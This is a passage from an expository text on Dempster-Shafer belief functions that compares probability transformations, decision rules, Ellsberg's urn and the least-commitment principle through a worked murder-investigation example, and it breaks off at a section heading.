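*On Probabilistic Transformations of Belief Functions* (Daniel, 2005) points out that Voorbraak intended the plausibility transformation to reduce computation, not to guide decisions. Daniel also shows that the transformation is equivalent to combining the belief function with a uniform probability distribution by Dempster's rule. It therefore uses the principle of indifference, as BetP does, but applies it once to the whole frame rather than within each focal set.

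Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, recommend the plausibility transformation for decisions. They reject Smets's separation of believing from betting because decisions create new uncertainties that people also have to reason about. In one of their examples, 30 sensors classify a target as friend or foe. Eleven of them work with probability 0.99, and of these, ten report a friend and one reports a foe. The other 19 work with probability 0.90, and of these, one reports a friend and 18 report a foe. Combining all the masses by Dempster's rule gives "friend" about 0.909, and so does applying the plausibility transformation to each report and multiplying. Applying BetP to each report and multiplying gives "foe" about 0.918.

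Smets would combine the masses first and then apply BetP, so he too would conclude that the target is a friend. The 0.918 is not absurd, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior gets exactly this figure by assuming that a broken sensor says "friend" or "foe" with equal probability. To get 0.909, the Bayesian must assume that each sensor, if broken, was certain to give the reading it gave. The example shows that it matters a great deal whether BetP is applied before or after combining the masses, but it does not show that the target is a friend.

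### Probabilities that contradict known chances

Suppose a belief function has mass 0.5 on {a} and 0.5 on {b1, b2, b3, b4}. All five possibilities have plausibility 0.5, so the plausibility transformation assigns each of them 0.2, even though the belief in a is 0.5. BetP assigns 0.5 to a and 0.125 to each of the others.

The same thing happens with the crime boss's die, which gave Mary a chance of 1/2 and otherwise meant Peter or Paul. The transformation gives 1/3 to each of the three. Cobb and Shenoy accept that someone who repeatedly bet on Mary at these odds would lose money, but they answer that BetP has the same weakness, since someone who uses it to bet on Mary against Peter at 2:1 will lose money if the boss always prefers Peter to Paul. The cases differ, though, because the bettor using BetP doesn't know what the boss prefers, while the bettor using the 1/3 odds knows that Mary's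 chance is 1/2 and ignores it.

Cobb and Shenoy also say that a probability needs to lie between belief and plausibility only if these are bounds on an unknown probability, an interpretation they consider incompatible with Dempster's rule. For that interpretation they recommend BetP. This reply is fair when nobody knows any chances, but it doesn't help with the die example.

Listing the options more finely makes the problem worse. If the investigator divides Mary's guilt into ten possible motives, each has plausibility 0.3, and together they get a probability of 3/5 = 0.6, twice the plausibility that Mary did it. BetP also changed with the list but never went above 0.3. In the three prisoners puzzle, the four combinations of who gets the pardon and whom the guard names all have plausibility 1/3. Each therefore gets a probability of 1/4, and Adam, who is pardoned in two of them, gets 1/2 before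 the guard has spoken. If he had listed only the three prisoners, he would have got the correct 1/3.

Smets offered a counter-example with 70 possibilities. The first has mass 0.30, the second has 0.01, and the remaining 0.69 is on the set containing every possibility except the first. BetP makes the first possibility 15 times as probable as the second, while the plausibility transformation makes the second 2.33 times as probable as the first. Cobb and Shenoy reply that if many independent bodies of evidence had this same form, Dempster's rule would move nearly all the mass to the second possibility. That is true, but BetP would also favour the second possibility then, and already does when applied to the combined masses from four such bodies of evidence. With only one, Smets's bet seems better, because 0.30 of the mass specifically supports the first possibility and only 0.01 specifically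 supports the second.

### Agreeing with mixtures or with Dempster's rule

BetP preserves known chances because, when belief functions are mixed, it averages their probabilities with the same weights. The masses in the crime boss's case are an even mixture of certainty that Mary did it and certainty that Peter or Paul did, so any rule that averages in this way must give Mary 1/2. The plausibility transformation does not, as the example of the host choosing a drink for one of two friends also showed.

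| | BetP | Plausibility transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with mixtures | yes | no |
| Agrees with Dempster's rule | no | yes |
| Always between belief and plausibility | yes | no |
| Unaffected by splitting an option | no | no |

No transformation can both respect mixtures and agree with Dempster's rule if it also treats options symmetrically and gives impossible ones probability 0. Smets proved that BetP is the only transformation that respects mixtures and meets the last two conditions, and BetP does not agree with Dempster's rule.

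*The intersection probability* (Cuzzolin, 2022) distinguishes transformations that respect mixtures from those related to Dempster's rule, and recommends a different one, the intersection probability, for people who start from probability intervals. It adds to each option's lower bound the same fraction of each interval's width, chosen so that the total is 1. In the example with a and the four b's, it agrees with BetP. For the three suspects it gives 0.435, 0.435 and 0.130, like the plausibility transformation, but after the alibi it gives Tom 0.85. It therefore respects neither mixtures nor Dempster's rule, but it keeps each option within its bounds.

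The choice depends on how the probabilities will be used. If someone collects all the evidence, transforms it once and then bets, agreement with Dempster's rule matters little, and BetP is safer because it never contradicts a known chance. The plausibility transformation suits someone who must turn each report into probabilities before combining them, as long as nobody uses the result to bet against known chances.

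### Keeping the interval

Both transformations discard information. For three options, they give 1/3 each whether the belief function is vacuous or puts mass 1/3 on every option. Other rules keep the difference by computing a lower and an upper expected utility:

E_low(act) = Σ m(A) × (the lowest utility of the act in A)

E_up(act) = Σ m(A) × (the highest utility of the act in A).

Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the field and explains most methods as combinations of two older theories. Within a focal set, the person knows nothing about which member is true, so a rule for decisions under complete ignorance sets the value of the act there. The person then averages these values, with the masses as weights, as in ordinary expected utility. Taking the lowest utility in each set gives E_low, taking the highest gives E_up, and taking the plain average gives the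 same result as BetP. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for decisions under ignorance, which becomes

E_α(act) = α × E_low(act) + (1 − α) × E_up(act),

where α, the pessimism index, runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose again that the search team gets utility 10 for searching the killer's home and 0 otherwise, but may now be able to search two homes:

| Homes searched | E_low | E_up | Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | BetP |
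|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phil's | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Mary's | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Phil's and Tom's | 7 | 10 | 8.2 | 9 |
| Phil's and Mary's | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5.5 |

If the team can search only one home, E_low gives no reason to choose Phil's over Mary's, but the Hurwicz rule does for any α below 1.

Denœux describes an argument by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz against taking the plain average. One stock returns 49, 70 or 2 in three economic scenarios, and another returns 22, 76 or 25. The averages are 40.3 and 41, so an investor who knows nothing about the scenarios buys the second. If the investor then splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, the averages become 42.5 and 36.25, and the investor buys the first stock. Arrow and Hurwicz required that deleting such a duplicate not change the choice. Together with three other conditions and some technical assumptions,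 this requirement implies that the choice depends only on the best and worst outcome of each act. Smets's answer to this argument is the betting frame, which leaves out life on Mars because the bet doesn't depend on it, but the Hurwicz rule doesn't need a betting frame.

It does need a value for α. Thomas Strat proposed interpreting α as the person's probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly for them. This is an odd probability, because which outcome is bad depends on the act. A person with α = 0.6 treats Tom as the more likely killer when considering whether to search Phil's home, and Phil as the more likely killer when considering whether to search Tom's.

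Another approach leaves some acts unranked. Levi would allow any act that is best under at least one probability function in the credal set. Mary's probability is at most 0.3, so under every function in the set at least one of the men has a probability of at least 0.35. If only one home can be searched, this rules out Mary's without using BetP or a pessimism index, but it leaves the choice between the men open. Giang and Shenoy (2010), in *A Decision Theory for Partially Consonant Belief Functions*, object that such methods can leave a person with many acts and no way to choose. Here, leaving the choice open seems right, since the evidence does not separate Phil from Tom.

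Interval rules are still in use. *Decision-Aware Approximation of Belief Functions for Evidential Combinatorial Optimization* (Afifi, 2026) uses them to choose routes through a network by their lower or upper expected cost. Both bounds come from the same masses, whereas a single probability function would give only one expected cost for each route.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg asked people to bet on his urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. They first chose between two bets, each paying $1:

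- The next ball is red.
- The next ball is yellow.

He then offered them a second pair:

- The next ball is red or black.
- The next ball is black or yellow.

Many people choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. No probabilities can explain both choices by expected utility, because the first requires red to be more probable than yellow and the second requires the reverse.

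With mass 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, the rules value the four bets as follows:

| Rule | Red | Yellow | Red or black | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetP | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Plausibility transformation | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| E_low | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| E_up | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

BetP implies indifference in both pairs. The plausibility transformation reverses the common choice in the first pair and gives red a probability of 0.20, although its chance is known to be 1/3. E_low and the Hurwicz rule reproduce the common choices, but E_low is extreme, since someone who followed it would pay nothing for a ticket on yellow.

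### Axioms for ambiguous evidence

The common choices violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event occurs, that shared outcome should not affect which act a person prefers. In the first pair, both bets lose if the ball is black, and in the second pair, both win. The pairs are otherwise identical, so anyone who prefers red in the first should prefer "red or black" in the second.

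Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, weaken Savage's principle. They call an event ambiguous if some focal set contains both possibilities in which it occurs and possibilities in which it doesn't. "Black" is ambiguous, because {black, yellow} has mass 2/3, while "red" is not. They apply the principle only when the event on which the acts share an outcome is unambiguous, so it no longer connects Ellsberg's two pairs. They cite experiments by Michèle Cohen and Jaffray suggesting that people follow this weaker principle.

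Their other main condition is the neutrality axiom. Each act turns the masses on possibilities into masses on sets of outcomes, and acts that produce the same masses on outcomes are equally good. Adding continuity and the requirement that an act whose outcomes are at least as good in every case is at least as good overall, they obtain

V(act) = Σ m(A) × v(worst outcome in A, best outcome in A),

where v is a number that rises, or at least does not fall, as either outcome improves. The Hurwicz rule is the special case with a constant α. In the general formula, a person's pessimism may depend on what is at stake.

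In the search team's table, searching Phil's home puts all the mass on the outcome set {0, 10}, and so does searching both Phil's and Mary's. The neutrality axiom therefore makes the extra search worthless, even if it is free and Mary may be the killer. Wakker (1999), in *Dempster-Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance*, regards this as the most questionable feature of the approach. Jaffray and Wakker answer that Bayesians also ignore improvements in cases to which they give probability 0. But a Bayesian who gives Mary probability 0 ignores her in every decision, whereas under the neutrality axiom, adding her home to a search of both men's homes raises E_low from 7 to 10.

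Giang and Shenoy treat plausibilities as likelihoods instead of bounds. Their theory covers partially consonant belief functions, whose focal sets fall into separate groups that don't overlap, with the sets in each group nested. Ellsberg's urn has two such groups, and the murder case has one. For a bet that pays 1 or 0, let λ be the plausibility of winning and ρ the plausibility of losing, both conditional on the group. In the simplest version of the theory, the bet is worth

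γλ / (γλ + (1 − γ)ρ)

within that group, and the person averages these values using the groups' probabilities. The number γ works like a prior probability of winning, and a value below 0.5 expresses aversion to ambiguity. With γ = 0.4, yellow is worth 2/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.27, and all four bets in Ellsberg's urn get the same values as under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.6.

The two theories give different values in the murder example. With γ = 0.4, a ticket on Mary is worth 0.17 under Giang and Shenoy's theory and 0.12 under the Hurwicz rule. A ticket on "a man did it" is worth 0.69 under their theory, slightly less than the belief of 0.7, and 0.82 under the Hurwicz rule. Giang and Shenoy can accept a value below the belief because they deny that Bel is a lower betting price. A more serious limitation is that their theory no longer applies when the neighbour says that the killer was left-handed, because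 the focal sets then include {Phil, Tom} and {Tom, Mary}, which overlap without being nested.

Axiomatic work has continued since *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* appeared in a journal in 2019. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) assigns each act an interval of utilities instead of one number, which can leave two acts unranked.

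### Whether common choices justify a rule

E_low predicts what many people choose, but this supports the rule as a guide only if their choices are reasonable. Denœux therefore calls for assessing separately how well each method describes decisions and how well it guides them. The argument for these choices is that red has a known chance and yellow does not, which gives a careful person a reason to prefer red that no single probability can express. Jaffray and Wakker add that their approach lets the person act on objective information alone, without inventing a proportion of yellow balls.

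Savage's side has a strong reply. Suppose someone will look at the ball and announce whether it is black before the person has to choose a bet. If it is black, the two bets in each pair pay the same. If it is not, both pairs come down to red against yellow, so whichever colour the person then prefers, they will want to reverse one of their original choices. Under Dempster's rule, the mass on {black, yellow} moves to {yellow}, so a person who chose red in the first pair would now prefer yellow, which has probability 2/3 against 1/3 for red. Conditioning the whole credal set instead gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1 and yellow a probability between 0 and 2/3, so a follower of E_low prefers red and regrets choosing "black or yellow" in the second pair. Giang and Shenoy mention this kind of inconsistency over time as a problem for the Hurwicz rule. The person could avoid it by sticking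 to the original plan, but would then act against their current preference.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a coin toss can remove the ambiguity. If a person who may bet on either black or yellow lets a fair coin choose the colour, the chance of winning is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, whatever the proportion of black to yellow in the urn. This is the same as the chance of drawing red. It holds even if the urn was filled to make the person lose, provided nobody could predict the coin.

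A belief function on the coin and the ball together can't represent this. Its focal sets include "heads, and black or yellow" and "tails, and black or yellow", and each contains a losing outcome. The belief in winning is therefore 0, as Paul's was when Peter guessed the sandwich by tossing a coin. The bet is worth 0 under E_low and 0.27 under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.6, although its chance of winning is known to be 1/3. BetP gives 1/3. Someone who keeps the full credal set, including the coin's independence from the urn, also gets 1/3 and can still prefer red to a plain bet on yellow.

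## The least-commitment principle

Decision rules for belief functions need a complete set of masses, but people often know only a few of a function's values. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, points out that an expert can hardly supply consistent numbers for every subset unless the frame is very small. An analyst may therefore ask for just a few beliefs, and many belief functions will usually fit the answers. Under the least-commitment principle, the analyst should choose the least committed of these functions.

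### Completing a colleague's beliefs

Smets imagines that you want to adopt a colleague's beliefs about three possibilities, a, b and c, but know only that Bel({a}) = 0.3 and Bel({b, c}) = 0.5. In the murder case, a could be Mary's guilt, and b and c Phil's and Tom's. The first value fixes m({a}) at 0.3. The second puts a mass of 0.5 somewhere within {b, c}, perhaps on b alone, on c alone or on the pair. The remaining 0.2 must lie on sets that contain a and at least one other possibility. The principle keeps each portion on the largest set available:

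m({a}) = 0.3, m({b, c}) = 0.5, m({a, b, c}) = 0.2.

Every other belief function that fits the two values gives every proposition at least as much belief as this one does, and gives some proposition more. For example, if you put the 0.5 on c alone, you would believe in Tom's guilt to degree 0.5, and nothing you know about your colleague's beliefs supports that.

Smets regards the principle as the core of the transferable belief model. If a degree of belief measures justified support, believing anything more strongly than the evidence justifies is an error. But the completed belief function is not a good guess at what your colleague thinks, because the colleague may well have had a definite opinion about Tom.

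The sets {a} and {b, c} do not overlap, so the result is not consonant. Least commitment produces nested sets only when the known values have a suitable form. In Denœux's example, an expert gives beliefs only for nested sets. If the expert's belief is 0.2 that Tom did it and 0.7 that a man did it, the principle assigns 0.2 to {Tom}, 0.5 to {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 to Ω. Known betting probabilities also lead to nested sets under one definition of "less committed".

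### Three definitions of "less committed"

There are three common ways to say that m₁ is at least as committed as m₂:

- **By plausibility:** Pl₁(A) ≤ Pl₂(A) for every A.
- **By commonality:** Q₁(A) ≤ Q₂(A) for every A.
- **By specialisation:** one can turn m₂ into m₁ by moving mass from sets to their subsets.

Smets uses the first. When the empty set has no mass, it means that m₁ gives every proposition at least as much belief as m₂ does, or equivalently that the credal set of m₁ lies inside that of m₂.

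Specialisation is the strictest definition. Moving mass to smaller sets never raises plausibilities or commonalities, so a specialisation is also at least as committed under the other two definitions. Neither of those implies the other, and neither implies specialisation. For consonant belief functions all three agree, and comparing contour functions is enough. The vacuous belief function is the least committed under each definition.

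Destercke and Dubois (2011), in *Idempotent Conjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, give an example where plausibility and commonality disagree about which of two mass functions is less committed. The example matches a case with two witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.5. One says the killer was a man, which fits Phil and Tom, and the other says the killer was left-handed, which fits Tom and Mary. If the witnesses are always both reliable or both unreliable, the masses are 0.5 on {Tom} and 0.5 on Ω. If exactly one of them is reliable, the masses are 0.5 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.5 on {Tom, Mary}.

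| | Right or wrong together | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Tom did it | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plausibility of "Phil or Mary" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Commonality of Ω | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected size of focal set | 2 | 2 |

The second belief function is less committed when the two are compared by plausibility, because it gives Tom's guilt no definite support, but the first is less committed when they are compared by commonality, because half its mass is on the whole frame.

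The last row is a numerical index, which can rank any two belief functions:

expected size = Σ m(A) × |A| = Σ Pl({x}), summed over all sets A and over all single possibilities x.

For Smets's example the index is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.9. Moving mass to smaller sets always lowers it, and a belief function that is more committed by plausibility or commonality never has a higher value. But the index depends only on the contour function, which is the same for both pairs of witnesses, so it cannot settle the disagreement. Nonspecificity, another index, uses the base-2 logarithm of |A| instead of |A|. It is about 0.79 for the first pair and 1 for the second, which is the same order that plausibility gives.

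### Maximum entropy

Bayesians have a similar principle for choosing a probability function when they know only some facts about it. They choose the function that fits those facts and has the highest entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x), which is larger the more evenly the probability is spread. Both principles are meant to avoid adding information that people do not have, but they represent a lack of information differently. With no constraints, maximum entropy gives each suspect a probability of 1/3, while least commitment gives the vacuous belief function.

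Maximum entropy and the least-commitment principle also give different results for Smets's two numbers. Suppose a Bayesian treats the numbers as lower bounds, giving Mary a probability of at least 0.3 and the two men together at least 0.5. The uniform distribution meets both bounds, so maximum entropy still gives each suspect 1/3, the same as with no information. The least committed belief function is no longer vacuous, and its betting probabilities are about 0.37 for Mary and 0.32 for each man.

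Maximum entropy depends on how one lists the options. With no constraints, if the list divides Mary's guilt into ten possible motives, the probability that she is guilty rises from 1/3 to 10/12. Moral and de Campos (2013) point out in *Partially Specified Belief Functions* that the least committed belief function does not change in this way. This is an advantage for someone who only has to report beliefs, but not for someone who has to bet, because BetP also depends on the list.

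Maximum entropy has the advantage that when the constraints are bounds like these, and at least one probability function meets them, exactly one such function has the highest entropy. The least-commitment principle does not guarantee a unique answer.

### When no belief function is the least committed

Moral and de Campos give a simple case. Suppose an expert's belief is 0.5 in each of "Phil or Tom", "Tom or Mary" and "Phil or Mary". Three of the mass functions that fit are:

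- 0.5 on {Phil} and 0.5 on {Tom, Mary};
- 0.5 on {Tom} and 0.5 on {Phil, Mary};
- 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Phil, Tom}.

For each suspect, some function on this list gives belief 0, so a least committed belief function would have to give all three suspects belief 0. The belief of 0.5 in each pair would then have to come from mass on the pair itself. The three masses would add up to 1.5, more than the allowed total of 1, as in Pearl's example of bounds that no belief function matches.

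One fallback is to minimise an index of specificity, Σ m(A) / |A|. The three mass functions above tie at 0.75, as do all mixtures of them, so Moral and de Campos suggest taking the average, which puts 1/6 on each suspect and 1/6 on each pair. Expected size can't distinguish the candidates either, because every belief function that fits the expert's answers gives each suspect a plausibility of 0.5 and so has an expected size of 1.5. The specificity index also depends on how the options are listed. If the list divides Mary's guilt into two motives, minimising the index gives 0.5 to {Phil, Tom} and 0.5 to the set containing both of Mary's motives. Belief in her guilt rises from 1/6 to 1/2 because she now has two entries on the list.

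The problem can't arise if an expert who gives beliefs for two overlapping sets always gives one for their intersection too. Then, if any belief functions fit the answers, one of those functions is the least committed. Smets's example meets this condition because {a} and {b, c} do not overlap. The principle sometimes works even when this condition isn't met. If the expert's belief is 0.6 in "Phil or Tom" and 0.7 in "Tom or Mary", at least 0.3 must lie on Tom, since the total mass can't exceed 1. The least committed answer is 0.3 on {Tom}, 0.3 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.4 on {Tom, Mary}.

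Moral and de Campos also doubt that an analyst should treat the expert's answers only as constraints. Suppose there are five suspects, and the expert volunteers a belief of 0.2 in each of three pairs, all of which include Phil. Under the specificity index, Phil alone gets 0.2 and the frame gets 0.8. But an expert who thought that would have said "0.2 for Phil". Moral and de Campos would put 0.2 on each of the three pairs and 0.4 on the frame, because people tend to mention the sets that their evidence bears on. They recommend this only when the expert chose which beliefs to report. That seems right, because an analyst who chose the questions can't infer anything from the choice.

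### Deriving Dempster's rules

Smets also uses least commitment in his argument for Dempster's rules, which starts from the premise that new evidence moves mass only from sets to their subsets. Klawonn and Smets (2013) give the proofs in *The Dynamic of Belief in the transferable belief model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, assuming that the proportions moved don't depend on the person's current masses.

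After Phil's alibi, for example, the 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} can go only to {Tom} or the empty set, and the 0.3 on Ω can go to any subset of {Tom, Mary}. The least committed choice is to move each portion to the largest set available, as Dempster's rule of conditioning does.

Zhou and Feng's update used a prior to reach the Bayesian's price for Tom. One can also describe it as a transfer of this kind, in which half of the 0.7 and a third of the 0.3 go to the empty set before rescaling. The least-commitment principle rules out this transfer because nothing forces that mass onto the empty set. But the principle is about avoiding unsupported belief, and it does not show that the Bayesian is wrong to trust the witness less after the alibi.

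For combining testimonies, Klawonn and Smets rely mainly on the requirement that the order of the evidence should not matter. Suppose that, for someone who starts out knowing nothing, the neighbour's report that the killer was left-handed puts a mass of 0.6 on {Tom, Mary} and 0.4 on Ω. If this person then learns for certain that a man did it, conditioning leaves 0.6 on {Tom} and 0.4 on {Phil, Tom}. The opposite order must give the same result, so the neighbour's report has to move 0.6 of any mass on {Phil, Tom} to {Tom}. It therefore moves 0.42 of the first witness's 0.7 to {Tom}, as Dempster's rule does.

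The step from "certain that a man did it" to "0.7 on a man because a witness said so" assumes fixed proportions. If the same fog affected both witnesses, 0.6 would be the wrong proportion. So the derivation assumes that the testimonies are distinct, and does not show how to combine them when they may not be.

Klawonn and Smets also consider all updates with fixed proportions that leave people at least as committed as the new evidence alone would make them, whatever they believed before. They prove that Dempster's rule is the least committed of these. But an investigator with only two testimonies to combine doesn't need a rule that works for every earlier opinion. Masses of 0.3 on {Tom}, 0.4 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on {Tom, Mary} preserve the belief of 0.7 in "a man" and 0.6 in "left-handed", and they give a belief of 0.3 in Tom's guilt, compared with 0.42 under Dempster's rule.

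### Evidence that may overlap

Those masses are correct if the two witnesses are both reliable as rarely as their individual reliabilities allow. When nobody knows how the sources depend on each other, one can apply the principle to all the possible combinations, but the result depends on the definition of commitment:

| Combination | {Tom} | {Phil, Tom} | {Tom, Mary} | Ω | BetP(Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
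| Least committed by plausibility | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Least committed by commonality | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

All three have the same contour function, and so the same expected size of 1.7. Two versions of the least-commitment principle give the lowest and the highest possible belief in Tom's guilt, and Dempster's rule gives a value between them. Destercke and Dubois report that when the inputs are consonant, as they are here, comparing by commonality always gives a single answer, the consonant belief function whose contour function is the minimum of the two original ones. Possibility theory has long used this minimum rule.

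*Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies* (Denœux, 2007) takes a different approach, following suggestions from Smets. It breaks a mass function into elementary pieces of evidence, each supporting one set. A piece with weight w supporting a set A puts mass 1 − w on A and w on Ω, so a smaller weight means stronger evidence. Any mass function with some mass on Ω is the combination of exactly one such collection of pieces, if weights above 1 are allowed. Smets interprets a weight above 1 as a "debt of belief", a reason not to believe A that other evidence must first outweigh.

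Dempster's rule, without rescaling, multiplies the two weights for each set. Denœux's cautious rule takes the smaller one:

w₁₂(A) = min(w₁(A), w₂(A)).

Combining a belief function with itself therefore leaves it unchanged. The witness's statement and the newspaper article that repeats it both give "a man" a weight of 0.3, so the combined weight is 0.3 and the belief stays at 0.7, whereas Dempster's rule raised it to 0.91.

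The cautious rule also avoids counting witness 2 twice when combining the conclusions of the two colleagues. Each colleague's conclusion gives "a man" a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the cautious rule gives a belief of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The correct figure was 0.925, and Dempster's rule gave 0.9775. The cautious rule's figure is too low because it loses the contribution of one of the other two witnesses.

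Denœux derives the cautious rule from the least-commitment principle using another ordering, in which one belief function is at least as committed as another if none of its weights is larger. Under this ordering, the rule gives the least committed belief function that is at least as committed as both inputs. The ordering is stricter than specialisation. Destercke and Dubois note that, unlike the other three orderings, it doesn't reduce to comparing contour functions when the focal sets are nested, and they find the intuition behind it unclear.

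The rule is not always cautious. In the fog, one witness gives {Phil, Tom} a weight of 0.3 and the other gives {Tom, Mary} a weight of 0.4. Neither witness supports the other's set, so taking the smaller weight for each set leaves both unchanged, and belief in Tom's guilt is 0.42, just as under Dempster's rule. The cautious rule prevents double counting when two sources support the same set, but here it can still overstate the belief in Tom's guilt, for which the right figure could be as low as 0.3.

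A second problem is that a report from somebody who knows nothing can raise a belief. Suppose the masses are 0.3 on {Phil, Tom}, 0.5 on {Tom, Mary} and 0.2 on Ω, which has the form of one of Denœux's examples. The weights are 2/5 for {Phil, Tom}, 2/7 for {Tom, Mary} and 7/4 for {Tom}. The uninformed report is represented by a vacuous belief function, which gives every set a weight of 1. Combining it with the first belief function lowers the weight of {Tom} from 7/4 to 1, and belief in Tom's guilt rises from 0 to 3/5 × 5/7 ≈ 0.43.

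Pichon and Denœux acknowledge that this behaviour is hard to interpret. They exclude it in their derivation of Dempster's unnormalised rule by requiring that a vacuous report change nothing. Among rules that meet this condition and combine the weights one set at a time, the unnormalised rule is the least committed under all four orderings. No such rule can also leave a belief function unchanged when it is combined with itself, so users have to choose between a rule that ignores vacuous reports and one that ignores repeated reports.

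*Cautious Conjunctive Merging of Belief Functions* instead proposes maximising the expected size of the focal sets. Destercke and Dubois compare the two methods on the masses just described and a second report with 0.3 on {Tom}, 0.4 on {Tom, Mary} and 0.3 on Ω. Denœux's rule gives a belief of 0.6 in Tom's guilt, while maximising expected size gives 0.3, and the second result is less committed by specialisation. But in the fog example every combination has the same expected size, so maximising it doesn't single one out. *Idempotent Conjunctive Combination of Belief Functions by Distance Minimization* uses distances between belief functions to get a unique answer. Destercke and Dubois conclude that outside the consonant case no canonical rule leaves repeated evidence unchanged, and that it may be better to keep a set of belief functions.

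### Choosing an ordering and acting on the result

According to Pichon and Denœux, the orderings seem equally well justified, and users choose between them by whether a solution exists and whether they can calculate it. These are sensible criteria for an engineer, but they don't show that the resulting belief is the one the evidence supports. In the fog example, the investigator must say whether belief in Tom's guilt should be 0.3 or 0.6, and can't settle this by appealing to caution.

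The choice can also change decisions. Suppose Tom has threatened a woman, and the police should guard her if the probability that he is the killer is at least 0.7. BetP gives 0.65 with the masses that are least committed by plausibility, so she gets no guard, but 0.75 with those that are least committed by commonality, so she gets one. The first investigator's greater reluctance to believe in Tom's guilt protects him from an unfounded accusation but exposes the woman to a greater risk.

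The principle affects the decision even if, as Smets can reply, it is only about beliefs and the consequences of mistakes belong in the utilities. The 0.7 threshold already reflects the utilities, but the investigator still needs a probability to compare with it, and calculates that probability by applying BetP to the masses the principle selected. A Bayesian would instead estimate how closely the two witnesses' errors are linked, and would then have no reason to favour either extreme unless the evidence about the fog supported it.

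## Why the least committed belief function has nested focal sets

The least-commitment principle can also be applied when all that anyone knows about a person's beliefs is how the person bets. Suppose a detective from another force has studied the murder and will trade tickets on Tom at 0.50, on Phil at 0.30 and on Mary at 0.20. You trust her evidence and want to adopt her beliefs, but she has told you only the prices. If she follows Smets, she got them by dividing each of her masses equally among the members of its set. Many different masses lead to the same prices:

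| Her masses might be | Belief that Tom did it | Expected size of focal set |
|---|---|---|
| {Tom} 0.5, {Phil} 0.3, {Mary} 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| {Tom} 0.5, {Phil} 0.1, {Phil, Mary} 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| {Phil, Tom} 0.6, {Tom, Mary} 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| {Tom} 0.2, {Phil, Tom} 0.2, Ω 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Belief functions with the same betting probabilities are called isopignistic. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, proposed adopting the least committed of them. This is the function in the last row, and its focal sets are nested.

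### From prices back to masses

To find the nested function, list the n outcomes in order of their betting probabilities, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, and set pₙ₊₁ = 0. The set of the top i outcomes then gets the mass

m({1, …, i}) = i × (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁).

For the detective's prices this gives

m({Tom}) = 1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2

m({Phil, Tom}) = 2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.2

m(Ω) = 3 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.6.

The algorithm in *Controling the number of focal elements* (Osswald, 2013) makes the formula easier to understand. All three suspects have a probability of at least 0.2, so a mass of 0.6 on Ω, shared equally, can give each of them 0.2. This covers all of Mary's probability and leaves 0.3 for Tom and 0.1 for Phil. A mass of 0.2 on the pair of Tom and Phil gives each man 0.1, and the last 0.2 goes to Tom alone.

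The plausibility of each outcome also has a simple formula,

Pl({i}) = Σ min(pᵢ, pⱼ), summed over all outcomes j, including i itself.

Tom's plausibility is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, Phil's is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, and Mary's is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Exactly one consonant belief function matches any given betting probabilities, so the recipe inverts the pignistic transformation for consonant belief functions. The first witness's testimony gave betting probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the recipe turns these back into masses of 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on Ω. Dubois and Prade had published the same formula in the early 1980s for a different reason, before anyone connected it with least commitment.

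### Why no other function has larger focal sets on average

Expected size is the simplest way to compare how committed two belief functions are. A short proof shows that the nested function has the largest expected size.

Give each outcome a score of 2 × rank − 1, so that Tom scores 1, Phil 3 and Mary 5. The average score, weighted by the betting probabilities, is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.4.

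This number depends only on the prices, so it is the same for every belief function in the table. Since each betting probability is made up of equal shares of masses, the number can also be written as

Σ m(A) × (average score of the members of A), summed over all focal sets A.

Now take any focal set with k members. The k lowest scores are 1, 3, …, 2k − 1, which add up to k², so the average score in the set is at least k. It equals k only if the set consists of the top k outcomes. Replacing each average score by the size of the set therefore gives

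expected size = Σ m(A) × |A| ≤ 2.4,

with equality only if every focal set consists of the top k outcomes for some k. Such sets are nested, and the prices then determine their masses. (If two outcomes have the same price, it doesn't matter which comes first, because a set that separates them gets no mass.)

In the third row of the table, {Tom, Mary} has two members but an average score of 3, because it leaves out Phil. The set has a mass of 0.4, so this difference of 1 lowers the expected size from 2.4 to 2.0.

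### The same answer by commonality

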